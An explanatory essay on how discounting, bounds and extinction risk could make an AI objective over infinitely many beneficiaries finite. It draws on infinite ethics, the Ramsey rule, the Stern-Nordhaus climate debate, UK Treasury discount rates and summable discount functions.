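# Discounting the future in an AI objective with infinitely many beneficiaries

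## Why an AI's objective may have to value infinitely many people

Discounting means giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it comes. Economists discount when they compare the cost of a dam or a carbon tax with gains that arrive decades later, and engineers discount when they train AI systems on tasks with no fixed end. They do this partly because, if the future never ends or holds infinitely many people, adding up everyone's welfare at full weight usually gives no finite total. An AI system instructed to do the most good for everyone who will ever live then has nothing definite to maximise. Discounting can make the total finite, but it does so by giving people less weight because they live later.

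### How an objective adds up rewards

An AI system's objective is the rule it uses to rank or score the outcomes of its actions. The objective's beneficiaries are all the beings whose welfare the rule counts.

Many AI systems learn to pursue an objective through reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to act in ways that bring more reward. The sum of the rewards is called the return. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where T is the last step. The system's goal is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

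A game of chess has a last step. Running a power grid does not, and there a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out. The usual repair is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward a little more than the one before:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at every step, the total discounted reward is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Any γ below 1 gives a finite total if the rewards are bounded. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that the discount factor is part of the objective and is unrelated to how long a step lasts. Choosing γ therefore means deciding what the system should value. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends at the next step. If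 a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 suits an agent expected to run for about two seconds.

Discounting future rewards may be sensible for a robot arm. But if the rewards stand for people's welfare, the discount factor γ determines how much a later life counts in the objective.

### Why a plain sum cannot rank infinite futures

Suppose the designers refuse to discount. Write the future as a welfare stream, an infinite list of welfare levels with one entry for each period, generation or person, and compare two of them:

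(1, 1, 1, 1, …)
(2, 2, 2, 2, …)

After n entries, the first stream has a running total of n and the second has 2n, so the second is always ahead and its lead keeps growing. But both totals grow without bound, and the standard theory of sums has only one positive infinity to assign to them. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) traces the problem to this shortage of infinite numbers, which forces all infinitely valuable things to be equal. An objective that compares totals is therefore indifferent between the two streams.

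That is hard to accept. In *Infinite Ethics*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) interprets the entries in the two lists either as days in the life of one immortal person or as whole lives of infinitely many people. He observes that there is a clear sense in which the stream of 2s is better under both interpretations. For this reason, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, call the view that compares only totals "naive" and expect nearly everyone to reject its verdict.

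Streams that mix good and bad lives are worse still, because they may not have even an infinite total. Joe Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* gives the example of infinitely many people at welfare +2 and infinitely many at −1. If we add them in the repeating order +2, −1, −1, the running total cycles through 2, 1 and 0 forever. If we alternate +2 and −1, it rises to infinity, and if we put three −1s after every +2, it falls to minus infinity. The people and their welfare are the same each time, and people have no inherent order, so the sum is undefined.

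### Infinitarian paralysis

Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed amount ε above zero, it contains infinitely many things (such as experiences, lives or whole societies) with value of at least ε and infinitely many with value of −ε or lower. Human beings can do only a finite amount of good or harm, and adding a finite quantity to an infinite one does not change it. So in a canonically infinite world, no possible act changes the total amount of good or bad. Anyone who judges acts by their effect on the total would have to regard ending world hunger and causing a famine as equivalent. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. It is his main worry, and he thinks a theory that cannot escape it deserves rejection.

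Switching from totals to averages does not help, since a finite change cannot move the average of an infinite population either. Theories that give extra weight to the worst off have the same problem. Pascal's wager asks people to stake everything on a small chance of Heaven, and a person can decline by admitting that they do not want Heaven infinitely much. But someone who holds that the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts cannot avoid infinite value this way, because it results from the adding. A designer could give an AI system a different objective, such as one with a ceiling, but it would no longer be the plain sum of everyone's welfare.

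### Whether the infinite case can be ignored

This problem matters in practice because cosmologists cannot rule out an infinite world. Bostrom argued from the standard Big Bang model that if space is flat or curves outward ("open"), and has the simplest overall shape, it is infinite and contains infinitely many planets and, with probability one, infinitely many people. Measurements since then fit a flat universe well. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which combines a large galaxy survey with observations of the oldest light in the sky, puts the curvature of space at 0.0021 ± 0.0011, where zero means flat. This slightly favours an open universe, but the difference from zero is too small to count against flatness.

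However, a flat space need not be infinite. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call the inference from flat to infinite a long-standing misconception. A flat space can close up on itself, like the screen of an old video game on which a ship that leaves at the right edge comes back at the left. Flat space can have 18 global shapes, some of them finite. Astronomers have searched the oldest light for the matching patterns that a closed-up space would produce. They have found no definitive sign of them, but the searches rule out only some shapes and sizes, so whether space is infinite remains open.

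The future may also be infinite. On the standard model, the universe expands forever, and Tarsney and Wilkinson note that on some versions of it chance fluctuations would keep producing life without end. Recent evidence suggests that dark energy, which causes the accelerating expansion, may be weakening, and this makes endless expansion less certain. In *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), the best fit of one model has the universe collapsing in about 20 billion years. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls such a "Big Crunch" a remote possibility.

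This problem arises even if an AI system is uncertain which of these is right. A system that maximises expected value multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If it gives an infinitely good future even a one-in-a-billion probability, any action that leaves that future possible has infinite expected value. If it also allows for an infinitely bad future, the expected value is undefined. In either case, expected value fails to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

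Carlsmith argues that the system should not set the probability of infinitely many people to zero, because an agent that starts from zero can never learn from evidence that it was wrong. He also admits that allowing such possibilities has odd consequences. For example, the expected height of a tree becomes infinite, since there is some minuscule chance that it is infinitely tall. People ignore such possibilities without a rule for doing so, but a program that computes expected values ignores them only if someone has written in an exception. Bostrom examines an exception of this kind under the name "infinity shades" and finds it ad hoc and liable to distort decisions even in mundane cases.

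### The reply that our reach is finite

A more promising reply is to count only what an action changes. Carlsmith describes this as measuring the drop and forgetting the bucket: in an infinite world where everyone is at 1, raising ten people to 2 adds 10, whatever the total may be. Tarsney and Wilkinson turn the thought into a principle. To compare two outcomes, subtract one from the other person by person and add up the differences, provided that sum is well defined. Take

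(0, 1, 1, 1, 1, …)
(1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …)

The differences are −1, 1, 1, and then zeros forever. They add up to 1, so the first outcome is better, even though both totals are infinite. Almost every serious proposal for infinite worlds is consistent with this principle, which lets an agent whose actions affect only finitely many people ignore everyone else.

Physics gives some reason to think that we can affect only finitely many people. According to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so nothing leaving Earth today, not even light, can ever reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe lie within that distance. Most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed this boundary, which cosmologists call the event horizon (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025).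 Inside the boundary, usable energy is gradually running down, which should limit how much can ever happen.

Bostrom raises several objections. A mild one is that the agent would have a duty to do good even when this does not make the world as a whole better. That is awkward for someone who judges the world by its total welfare, but most people could accept it. His second objection is more serious. The agent cannot be certain that current physics is right. If it gives any positive probability to being able to change the welfare of infinitely many people, each by at least some fixed amount, then the expected value of the changes it makes is undefined too, and the paralysis returns.

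One could try to prevent this with a rule that the objective counts only effects that travel no faster than light, whatever the truth about physics. But then the agent would have to ignore faster-than-light effects even if it came to think them likely, which Bostrom finds plainly wrong. The rule also might not work, because in some cosmologies, such as a spatially infinite universe that goes through endless cycles, effects that travel no faster than light could still reach infinitely many people.

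Ord warned that his limits may not hold if the expansion of the universe does not keep accelerating. The later paper *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) works out a model in which the acceleration stops between 27 and 92 billion years from now. In that model, the expansion continues ever more slowly and there is no event horizon, so a signal sent today would eventually reach any galaxy, though there might not be anyone there to benefit.

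A stranger route to infinite stakes needs no new physics. If the universe contains infinitely many agents very like the AI, facing very similar choices, its decision to help someone is evidence that they will help as well. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what one would expect to be true on learning that one had done it, so the value of saving one life would include the infinitely many lives the other agents would be expected to save. Carlsmith regards the theory as unusual but worth some credence.

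The reply that an agent can affect only finitely many people works well for ordinary choices, where two actions differ for finitely many people and the agent takes that for granted. But it doesn't guarantee that an objective will work in every case. Tarsney and Wilkinson, who defend the reply, concede that improbable cases of infinite influence leave substantial problems unsolved. Designers who want that guarantee must either give the objective a rule for infinite cases or build it so that infinite values cannot arise.

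### What the weights attach to

Discounting is the best-known way to build such an objective. A discount function assigns each date a weight, such as the powers of γ above, and the objective multiplies the welfare at that date by the weight. Two conditions on equal treatment involve permutations, which rearrange the welfare levels in a stream without changing them. Finite Anonymity requires that the value stay the same when finitely many people swap welfare levels, and Strong Anonymity requires this for every permutation, even one that moves infinitely many people. Under Weak Pareto, an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it, while under Strong Pareto it is enough that someone is better off and nobody is worse off. A plain sum over finitely many people meets all four conditions, but Strong Anonymity and Strong Pareto conflict when there are infinitely many people.

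Weights can attach to dates, places or persons. Weights on dates treat everyone alive at the same moment alike. If infinitely many people are alive at once, the total for the first date is already infinite, so these weights don't help. Bostrom concludes that discounting would have to cover distance in space as well. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought it absurd to care less about the effects of our acts at some percentage per yard. A weight on a person applies to that person's whole life and need not depend on when or where they live.

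A world that looks wonderful on every day can still be terrible for everyone who lives in it. Carlsmith retells a case in which an infinite line of immortal people all start out happy. On the first day the first person becomes permanently sad, on the second day the second person does, and so on. On any given day, only finitely many people are sad and infinitely many are happy. Yet each person has at most finitely many happy days, followed by an eternity of sad ones. Carlsmith would rather have the reverse, where everyone starts sad and becomes happy in turn, because people seem to him more fundamental to morality than times.

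An acceptable objective for infinitely many beneficiaries would have to meet several demands, and one objective may not be able to meet them all. It should give every option a finite value, so that the system can compare options and weigh risks. It should be consistent over time, so that the system does not abandon a plan when it has learned nothing new. It should be impartial between people, whenever and wherever they live, and its value should still change when any one of them gains or loses.

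## Where exponential discounting comes from in economics and climate ethics

Economists gave benefits less weight the later they came long before anyone trained an AI system that way. They call this exponential discounting when the weight shrinks by the same factor every year, and usually state it as an annual rate. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains the idea with a loan. At 3% annual interest, £103 a year from now has a present value of £100. In general, the present value of a benefit t years away is its size divided by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate.

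A government may use an exponential discount rate to judge a flood barrier because later people may be richer, because they may never be born, or because it cares less about them. Designers of an AI system whose objective counts welfare cannot copy the whole rate, because part of it does not reflect how much anyone's welfare matters.

### The Ramsey rule

In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, asked how much of its output a nation should save. He took the size of future populations as given, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* explains, so the question was how to share consumption between generations. Economists now write his answer as

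r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The remaining term, δ, is the rate of pure time preference, which gives later welfare less weight only because it is later.

The formula follows from adding up welfare over time. Let c be consumption per person and U(c) the welfare it brings. Welfare in year t has weight e^(−δt), which shrinks at a rate of δ per year.

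1. One more unit of consumption in year t raises that year's welfare by U′(c), the slope of U at that year's consumption. It adds e^(−δt) × U′(c) to the weighted sum.
2. Suppose the slope falls as a power of consumption, so that U′(c) = c^(−η). If consumption grows steadily at rate g, then by year t the slope is e^(−ηgt) times what it is today.
3. A unit of consumption in year t is therefore worth e^(−(δ + ηg)t) times as much as a unit today, and goods lose value at the rate δ + ηg.

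With η = 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much welfare from an extra pound. At 2% growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years, so an extra pound does half as much good then, even with δ at zero. If later people were poorer, g would be negative, and the growth term would make an extra pound for them count for more.

For Ramsey, r was the return on investment, and the equation was the condition for saving the right amount. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, cite an interpretation by the economist Partha Dasgupta, in which r is the rate at which a society can exchange consumption now for consumption later, and δ + ηg is the rate at which it may ethically do so. If investments return more than δ + ηg, the society should save more.

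### Discounting goods and discounting welfare

British practice shows the difference between the two kinds of discounting. The Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to judging public spending, discounts most benefits at 3.5% a year but health at 1.5%. The two-point difference is the growth term, which reflects that a pound is worth less to a richer person. The guide leaves this term out for health because it assumes that a unit of health is worth no less to a richer person. Freeman and Groom would prefer to convert health into money and then discount it like everything else. They point out that this gives practically the same result if the money value of health rises by 2% a year.

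An AI system that scores outcomes by welfare is in the same position as the health planner. Its model of the world should already predict that a richer person gains little from another pound, so applying the full 3.5% rate to welfare would count growth twice. At that rate, welfare 200 years away would keep about 0.1% of its weight, whereas at the Green Book's own δ of 0.5% it would keep 37%.

When an objective is stated in welfare, the only parts of the usual discount rate that still need a justification are pure time preference and the chance that the beneficiaries will never exist.

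### The chance that nobody will be there

If humanity has the same small probability h of dying out every year, whatever anyone does, its chance of surviving t years is about e^(−ht). Multiplying welfare in year t by e^(−ht) changes the sum exactly as adding h to δ would. By the same arithmetic, engineers can interpret 1 − γ as the chance that a process ends at the next step. An evaluator who cared equally about everyone would still have to use h, because it is a probability.

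Even small annual extinction risks deserve suspicion, because they imply large risks over a century. Freeman and Groom calculate that a risk of 0.1% a year means a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, and that 1% a year means 63%. The astronomer Martin Rees once gave humanity even odds of surviving the century, which corresponds to about 0.7% a year.

Some older British estimates mistakenly treated the share of the population that dies each year, also about 1%, as support for a similar figure, even though other people replace those who die. Freeman and Groom imagine two societies with constant populations and equal welfare at every date. A newborn replaces each person who dies, but everyone dies at 65 in the first society and at 70 in the second. A discount rate based on individual deaths would value the first society's future less, despite the equal welfare.

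A constant h also assumes that nobody can change it. For an AI system choosing between policies, this may be the assumption that matters most. At a steady 0.2% a year humanity can expect about 500 more years, and at 0.1% about 1,000. A policy that halves the risk therefore doubles the expected length of the future, but a system with the old risk built into its discount rate would miss most of the benefit. Freeman and Groom recommend leaving extinction out of the discount rate and modelling such risks directly. (If h is constant but unknown, the weights no longer shrink by the same factor each year.)

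### Stern and Nordhaus

The parameters became the subject of public dispute in 2006, when a team led by the economist Nicholas Stern reported to the British government on climate change. Their report, the Stern Review, set δ at 0.1%, solely to allow for the chance of extinction. With η = 1 and growth of 1.3%, this gave a discount rate of 1.4%. According to *Comparing Time Present with Time Future*, many readers thought the Review proposed discounting everything at 0.1%, confusing the discounting of welfare with the discounting of goods.

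William Nordhaus, who had built DICE, an influential model of the climate and the economy, thought 1.4% was far too low. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) argued that the Review's call for immediate, sharp cuts in emissions depended decisively on its discounting and would not hold under more conventional assumptions. His own model at that time used δ = 1.5% and η = 2, which gives a discount rate of 5.5% when growth is 2%.

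If these rates hold for 200 years, preventing $1 million of damage at the end of that time is worth about $62,000 today at Stern's rate and about $22 at Nordhaus's. Most of the difference comes from the growth term. For an objective stated in welfare, only the values of δ matter. Welfare 200 years away keeps about 82% of its weight at 0.1% a year and about 5% at 1.5%, a sixteenfold difference.

Stern chose δ on ethical grounds. Nordhaus chose δ and η so that together they would match the returns people earn on their investments, and he denied that this endorsed the existing distribution of income. His position has since shifted slightly. According to Freeman and Groom, the 2023 version of DICE sets δ at 1% and η at 1.5. At that δ, welfare 200 years from now would get about 14% of the weight given to welfare today.

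### What experts and governments use

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed more than 200 experts and found more agreement than the Stern dispute suggests. The experts recommended rates from 0 to 10%, with a mean of 2.27%, but more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable and over 90% accepted a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%.

That agreement is about discounting goods. For δ alone, the survey's mean answer was 1.1%, the median 0.5% and the most common zero. Nesje and colleagues (2023) later put the question to philosophers, whose answers had a median of zero and a mean of 0.9%. So people can agree on a rate of 2% for public projects while disagreeing about whether later welfare counts for less.

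Official rates differ more. Some governments build theirs from the Ramsey rule, while others start from market returns, reasoning that public money could have earned that return elsewhere. The table uses guidance collected by Freeman and Groom. The last column shows how much the stated δ would discount future welfare if it stayed constant.

| Country | Discount rate for goods | δ within it | Weight left on welfare after 200 years |
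|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.5% | 0.5% | 37% |
| Sweden | 3.5% | 0.5% | 37% |
| Ireland | 4% | 1% | 14% |
| Canada | 3%, or 7% from market returns | 0–0.5% | 37–100% |
| New Zealand | 2%, or 8% from market returns | 0–2% | 2–100% |
| United States | 3% and 7%, from market returns | none stated | – |

The American figures date from 2003. The Biden administration replaced them with 2% in 2023, and President Trump restored them in 2025. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* kept its discount rate at 3.5% in February 2026, made up of 0.5% for δ, 2% for growth and 1% for catastrophic risk.

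In June 2026 Freeman and Groom, commissioned by the Treasury to review the discount rate, recommended 3% for the first 30 years and lower rates after that. They would keep δ at 0.5%, largely because it is the median expert view. *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting*, a submission on the same question from the research centre CETEx, recommended setting δ to zero, arguing that any higher value favours present generations in a way that is hard to justify morally. Freeman and Groom accept that the most direct moral argument supports zero, and their 0.5% is a compromise between that argument and several others.

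### The case for pure time preference

One of those other arguments is mathematical and comes from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who asked in 1960 how infinite consumption streams would be ranked under a few reasonable conditions. In Freeman and Groom's account, the ranking must cover every pair of streams, and tiny changes to a stream must not make its value jump. More consumption at any date, with no less at the others, must be an improvement. The value of what happens at one date must not depend on what happens at another, so the total is a weighted sum over dates. The last condition, stationarity, is that two streams that begin alike must be ranked as their continuations would be if those began now. Stationarity forces the weights to be powers of a single number β (1, β, β², β³ and so on).

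We still have to show that β is below 1. If β were 1, raising the entries of the stream (1, 1, 1, …) to 2, one date at a time, would add the same amount at each step, and the value would eventually pass any finite number. But the stream (2, 2, 2, …) is better than all of these streams and has a finite value, so their values can't grow without limit. The steps must therefore shrink, which means β is below 1 and δ is above zero.

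The argument is sound, but it gives no reason to think that a later person's pain matters less. It shows that an evaluator with δ = 0 must give up one of the conditions, perhaps the requirement to rank every pair of streams, or stationarity, which conflicts with equal treatment. Koopmans's conditions also set no minimum for δ. A rate of 0.0001% a year satisfies them, and at that rate welfare 200 years away keeps 99.98% of its weight.

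Another argument concerns what an undiscounted sum would demand of people alive now. Imagine an economy whose output is a return of r on its capital and which grows only by saving. If people save a share s of output, growth is sr, and putting this into the Ramsey rule gives

s = (r − δ) / ηr

With a return of 5%, η = 1 and Stern's δ of 0.1%, people should save 98% of everything they produce. At δ = 0 they should save all of it, and nobody would ever consume anything. The Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern* quotes an example from Nordhaus in which a "wrinkle" in the climate costs 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. By his calculation, the Stern Review's method would justify spending about $7 trillion today, 15% of a year's world consumption, to remove it. The sum is so large because the loss never ends and a near-zero δ counts the distant years almost in full.

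In the saving formula, raising δ to 1.5% only lowers the saving rate to 70%, whereas raising η to 2 and leaving δ at 0.1% lowers it to 49%. Much of the excessive demand for saving therefore comes from giving too little weight to the fact that later generations will be richer. But if η describes how welfare really responds to consumption, designers cannot pick whatever value gives a comfortable answer.

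Another option is to limit directly what the present has to give up. Freeman and Groom discuss a proposal of this kind by the philosopher J. Paul Kelleher, who would keep δ at zero in the calculation and deal with unfair burdens in a separate process. Discounting is a less precise way to limit those burdens, since it lowers the weight of later people even when nobody is asking the present for a sacrifice. At 0.5% a year, one hospital today is worth as much as two identical hospitals in 140 years. Freeman and Groom use the hospital example against both discounting and δ = 0, because with δ = 0 and no growth or risk, a planner would be indifferent between a hospital now and the same hospital in a thousand years.

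The economist Kenneth Arrow instead defended pure time preference by arguing that a generation may give some priority to its own members, while still having duties to later ones, much as people may do more for their own children than for strangers. Most people accept something like this, but such ties do not weaken by a fixed percentage each year. A person born in 400 years is no more a stranger to us than one born in 300, yet at a discount rate of 1.5% a year the later person would count for less than a quarter as much. Priority for one's own would also give less weight to strangers alive today, whereas discounting by date gives them full weight.

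Lastly, people do discount, and one can try to estimate δ from their behaviour. Nordhaus's method takes the market return, subtracts the growth term and treats the remainder as pure time preference, which commonly gives between 1% and 1.5%. But the remainder also includes every error in the model, such as wrong assumptions about growth, risk or taxes. People who are not yet born also have no part in setting market prices.

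Even the amount that living people save may understate how much they care about the future. Nesje (2024) points out that when people save for their own descendants, they also benefit everyone else who cares about the next generation, but they ignore this benefit when deciding how much to save. In his model, if people care about other families' descendants only 10–20% more than their saving reveals, the efficient discount rate falls by 20–40%. Studies that ask people directly what society should do usually find a δ of around 1% or less, but one recent study found about 4%.

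Market returns are better used to estimate what a project's money could achieve elsewhere. If an ordinary investment would leave people in 2200 better off than a climate project of the same cost, that is a good reason to prefer the investment. An AI system that compares how each option affects people's welfare takes this into account without weighting welfare by date.

### The case against it

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. His contemporary Arthur Pigou wrote that "our telescopic faculty is defective", meaning that people see later pleasures as smaller, as they see distant objects. Both argued that if two people's lives are equally good, when they are lived is no reason to value one above the other.

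Ramsey had spoken differently in an earlier after-dinner talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* quotes him as saying that he applied perspective to time as well as space. He said that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this at compound interest was "almost nothing". It is unclear whether he later changed his mind. The two statements may also be compatible, because a person's private outlook need not settle what a nation should do for its successors. A defender of Arrow's view can answer Pigou's charge of faulty perception by saying that parents who put their own children first are not misperceiving anything. But this reply supports partiality only towards people with whom one has some tie.

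Derek Parfit's comparison of discounting over time with caring less about people for every yard of distance is harder to answer. One reply is that time differs from space because later people are usually richer, our predictions about them are worse, and they may not exist at all. These points are true, but an evaluator can include each one directly, and they would matter just as much if they varied with distance. The need for a finite total doesn't answer Parfit either, because, as Bostrom saw, it would be just as good a reason to discount by distance.

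### When the evaluator is an AI

Some of these reasons depend on who is evaluating. A person who prefers a smaller pleasure today to a larger one next year gives up something of their own, whereas a government that discounts takes from one person to give to another. Freeman and Groom therefore exclude private impatience from the public discount rate. An AI system acting for everyone who will ever live is in the same position as the government, except that it doesn't belong to any generation.

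Special ties therefore count only if the system adopts them from the people it serves. An assistant that manages one family's savings can reasonably favour the grandchildren, as the family would. But the ties of whoever gives the instructions are a poor guide for a system meant to benefit everyone, because each later generation could claim the same priority.

Observed behaviour might still be evidence of what the public would approve. A designer could argue that a powerful system should follow people's considered judgement about the future even where that judgement is mistaken. But that argument concerns legitimacy and does not show that later welfare is worth less. The only people who can be consulted also gain from a high δ.

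The worry about sacrifice is more serious when an AI system makes the decision, because the system would be imposing the sacrifice on people who had not agreed to it, whereas a generation that decided to save 98% of its output would have chosen to. This is a strong reason to protect people with a limit on what the system may take from anyone. Unlike a discount rate, such a limit would also protect people in later centuries.

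Koopmans's argument applies equally when the evaluator is a machine. It does not depend on impatience, and a program that compares endless futures by a single number needs that number to be finite. Any constant δ above zero is enough, however small. A result by the economist Antony Millner (2020) makes it harder to insist on a constant rate. He considers planners who think they might one day revise their ethical views, as a cautious AI system presumably should. If zero is among the values of δ they might come to accept, the rate they apply to the distant future tends towards zero. If it falls too quickly, the total becomes infinite again.

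## Which discount functions and bounds give a finite total

How quickly the weights must shrink depends on how much welfare is possible in a single period. Suppose welfare in each period stays between −B and B, for some positive number B. If the weights add up to a finite number W, the discounted total must lie between −BW and BW, however long the future lasts. If the weights add up to infinity, the stream (B, B, B, …) has an infinite total. So when welfare per period is bounded, every stream has a finite total exactly when the weights are summable, meaning that their infinite sum is finite.

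Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines a discount function as a list of non-negative weights with a finite sum. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, keep the same condition in the standard theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate.

Summable weights also deal with streams that mix good and bad lives, whose plain sum can depend on the order of adding. Once each entry carries its own weight, and the weights are summable, every order gives the same total. (Moving people to other dates is a different matter, because it changes their weights.)

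### How far ahead the weight lies

With exponential discounting at 1% a year, the weights sum to about 100, so an endless stream of equally good years is worth about 100 times its first year. Half of that value comes in the first 69 years, 90% in the first 230 and 99% in the first 461. An agent that ignored everything after year 461 would misjudge the total by at most 1% of the largest possible total.

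The effective horizon is the length of time that contains all but a chosen small share of the remaining weight. Under exponential discounting, this length is the same at every date. Leike lists other summable weights for which it grows as time passes. The table shows a few cases, assuming the weights stay fixed to calendar years.

| Weight in year t | Sum of all the weights | Time for half the remaining weight, from year 100 | The same, from year 10,000 |
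|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−0.01t) | about 100 | 69 years | 69 years |
| e^(−√t)/√t | about 0.95 | 14 years | 139 years |
| 1/t² | about 1.6 | 100 years | 10,000 years |
| 1/(1 + t) | infinite | none | none |
| 1 (no discounting) | infinite | none | none |

The hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t) shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite. In 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, the terms after the first two can be split into groups that each add up to more than 1/2. The first group is 1/3 + 1/4, the second is the next four terms, and the third is the next eight. There are infinitely many such groups, so the sum passes every finite number. It grows very slowly, reaching about 7.5 after a thousand years and 21 after a billion.

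*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites a large body of evidence that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount roughly hyperbolically, which can make them reverse their preferences as a reward comes closer. The paper's learning agents discount the same way, but they played games that end, so the infinite sum never arose. A designer who copied human time preferences into an objective for an endless future would get an infinite total even with a cap on welfare per period.

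### When welfare grows

Capping each person's welfare does not cap welfare per period if the population keeps growing. Suppose everyone has the same welfare, the population grows by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 1%. Each year's weighted welfare is then about 1% larger than the last, so year 1,000 counts for about 22,000 times as much as this year, and the total is infinite. The total is finite only if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate. But then how much a person in 2300 counts depends on how quickly the designers expect the population to grow, which has nothing to do with that person.

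Population growth of 2% a year can't last, because eight billion people growing at that rate would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe in little more than 8,000 years. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a steady speed grows much more slowly in the long run, with the cube of time. Under exponential discounting at any rate, the weights eventually shrink faster than this population grows. At 1% a year, its weighted welfare rises until year 300 and then falls towards zero, and the total is finite. Weights of 1/t² would give an infinite total, since the exponent would have to be above 4 for the total to be finite.

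However, Bostrom objects that for any discount rate we can describe a world in which value grows faster than the weights shrink. For any positive weights w(t), if welfare at date t is 1/w(t), every date contributes exactly 1 and the total is infinite. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the world would have to be 22,000 times as good in year 1,000 as it is today, which is strange but not contradictory.

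For an agent that maximises expected value, even a tiny probability of such a world makes the expected total infinite. The objective itself must therefore cap the welfare it counts in each period; predicting that welfare will stay below some level is not enough. Caps are routine in reinforcement learning, where designers choose the range of the reward, and Leike assumes rewards between 0 and 1. When the reward stands for the welfare of everyone alive, a cap means that once welfare in a period reaches it, making more people happy in that period adds nothing.

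Without a cap, the only weights that give every stream of finite welfare levels a finite total are those that are zero from some date onwards. Leike's definition allows a designer to choose such a cutoff date, but the agent would then have no reason to prevent a poison that starts killing people the year after the cutoff. Bostrom calls the region beyond such a limit an "ethics-free zone" and thinks it makes a travesty of the idea that everyone's welfare adds up. He also notes that a cutoff doesn't guarantee a finite total if a single person or place before it could have infinite value.

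### Infinitely many people at one date

If infinitely many people are alive at once, the weights have to fall with distance as well as time. Ord adds up welfare across an infinite space by expanding a sphere from a central point and counting the welfare its surface reaches. If people are spread evenly, the number in each thin shell grows with the square of its radius r, much as a population grows over time. A weight of 1/r² therefore makes every shell contribute the same amount, so the total is infinite. With a weight of 1/r³, the shells contribute in proportion to 1/r, and the total is still infinite. The weights must shrink faster than 1/r³, as exponential weights do.

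A spatial discount can be too small to notice on Earth. If a person's weight fell by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every light year of distance, someone on the far side of the planet would count for about two billionths less than a neighbour. Parfit's objection to caring less about people with each yard of distance would still apply in principle, but the discount would not realistically change any decision about people on Earth.

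Choosing the centre is a more awkward problem. Ord points out that physical space is widely thought to have no privileged origin, and relativity makes it harder still to say how far away someone is "now". If the centre is wherever the AI system is, two copies in different galaxies could disagree about which of two outcomes is better, even though they have the same objective and information. Fixing the centre at Earth would make the copies agree, but the only reason to choose Earth is that the designers lived there.

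### Extinction risk that nobody knows exactly

Even without pure time preference, the chance of extinction can make the total finite. If the yearly chance h is known and above zero, the survival probabilities e^(−ht) are summable, and their sum is the expected length of the future, about 1/h years. Fedus and colleagues, following earlier work by the biologist Peter Sozou, explain that an agent unsure of h should average the survival probabilities over all the values of h it thinks possible. These averages may not be summable.

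Suppose the agent knows only that h lies somewhere between 0 and a maximum m, and regards every value in that range as equally likely. Averaging e^(−ht) over the range gives

expected survival to year t = (1 − e^(−mt)) / (mt)

When t is large, e^(−mt) is close to zero, so the survival probability is about 1/(mt). This shrinks no faster than the hyperbolic weights, so the sum is infinite. If m is 1% a year, the probability of surviving 1,000 years is about 10%. If the hazard were known to be 0.5%, the average of the range, that probability would be 0.7%. For 10,000 years, the probability is 1% with the uncertain hazard and about 2 × 10^(−22) with the known one.

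A species certain to die out eventually can still have an infinite expected lifespan, because its hazard may be arbitrarily small. With m at 1%, hazards between 0.1% and 1% contribute about 230 years to the expected length of the future. Hazards between 0.01% and 0.1% are ten times less likely but imply a future about ten times longer, so they contribute another 230 years. Every further tenfold step towards zero adds the same amount, and there are infinitely many steps. Surviving longer doesn't make the expected lifespan finite, since each safe century makes the small hazards relatively more likely.

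Ord uses this case to show that a total can be infinite even if we don't believe the future is infinite. He adds that the expected duration can also be infinite when the hazard falls over time.

Other beliefs about the hazard do give a finite sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses gamma distributions for the hazard, which make expected survival 1/(1 + t/β)^α. The sum is finite only if α is above 1, and then it is about β/(α − 1). If we hold the average hazard at 1% a year, the expected future lasts 200 years with α = 2, 1,100 years with α = 1.1 and forever with α = 1. A hazard known to be exactly 1% would give 100 years. These beliefs share the same average hazard but differ in how much probability they give to hazards close to zero, and human history is far too short to show which is right.

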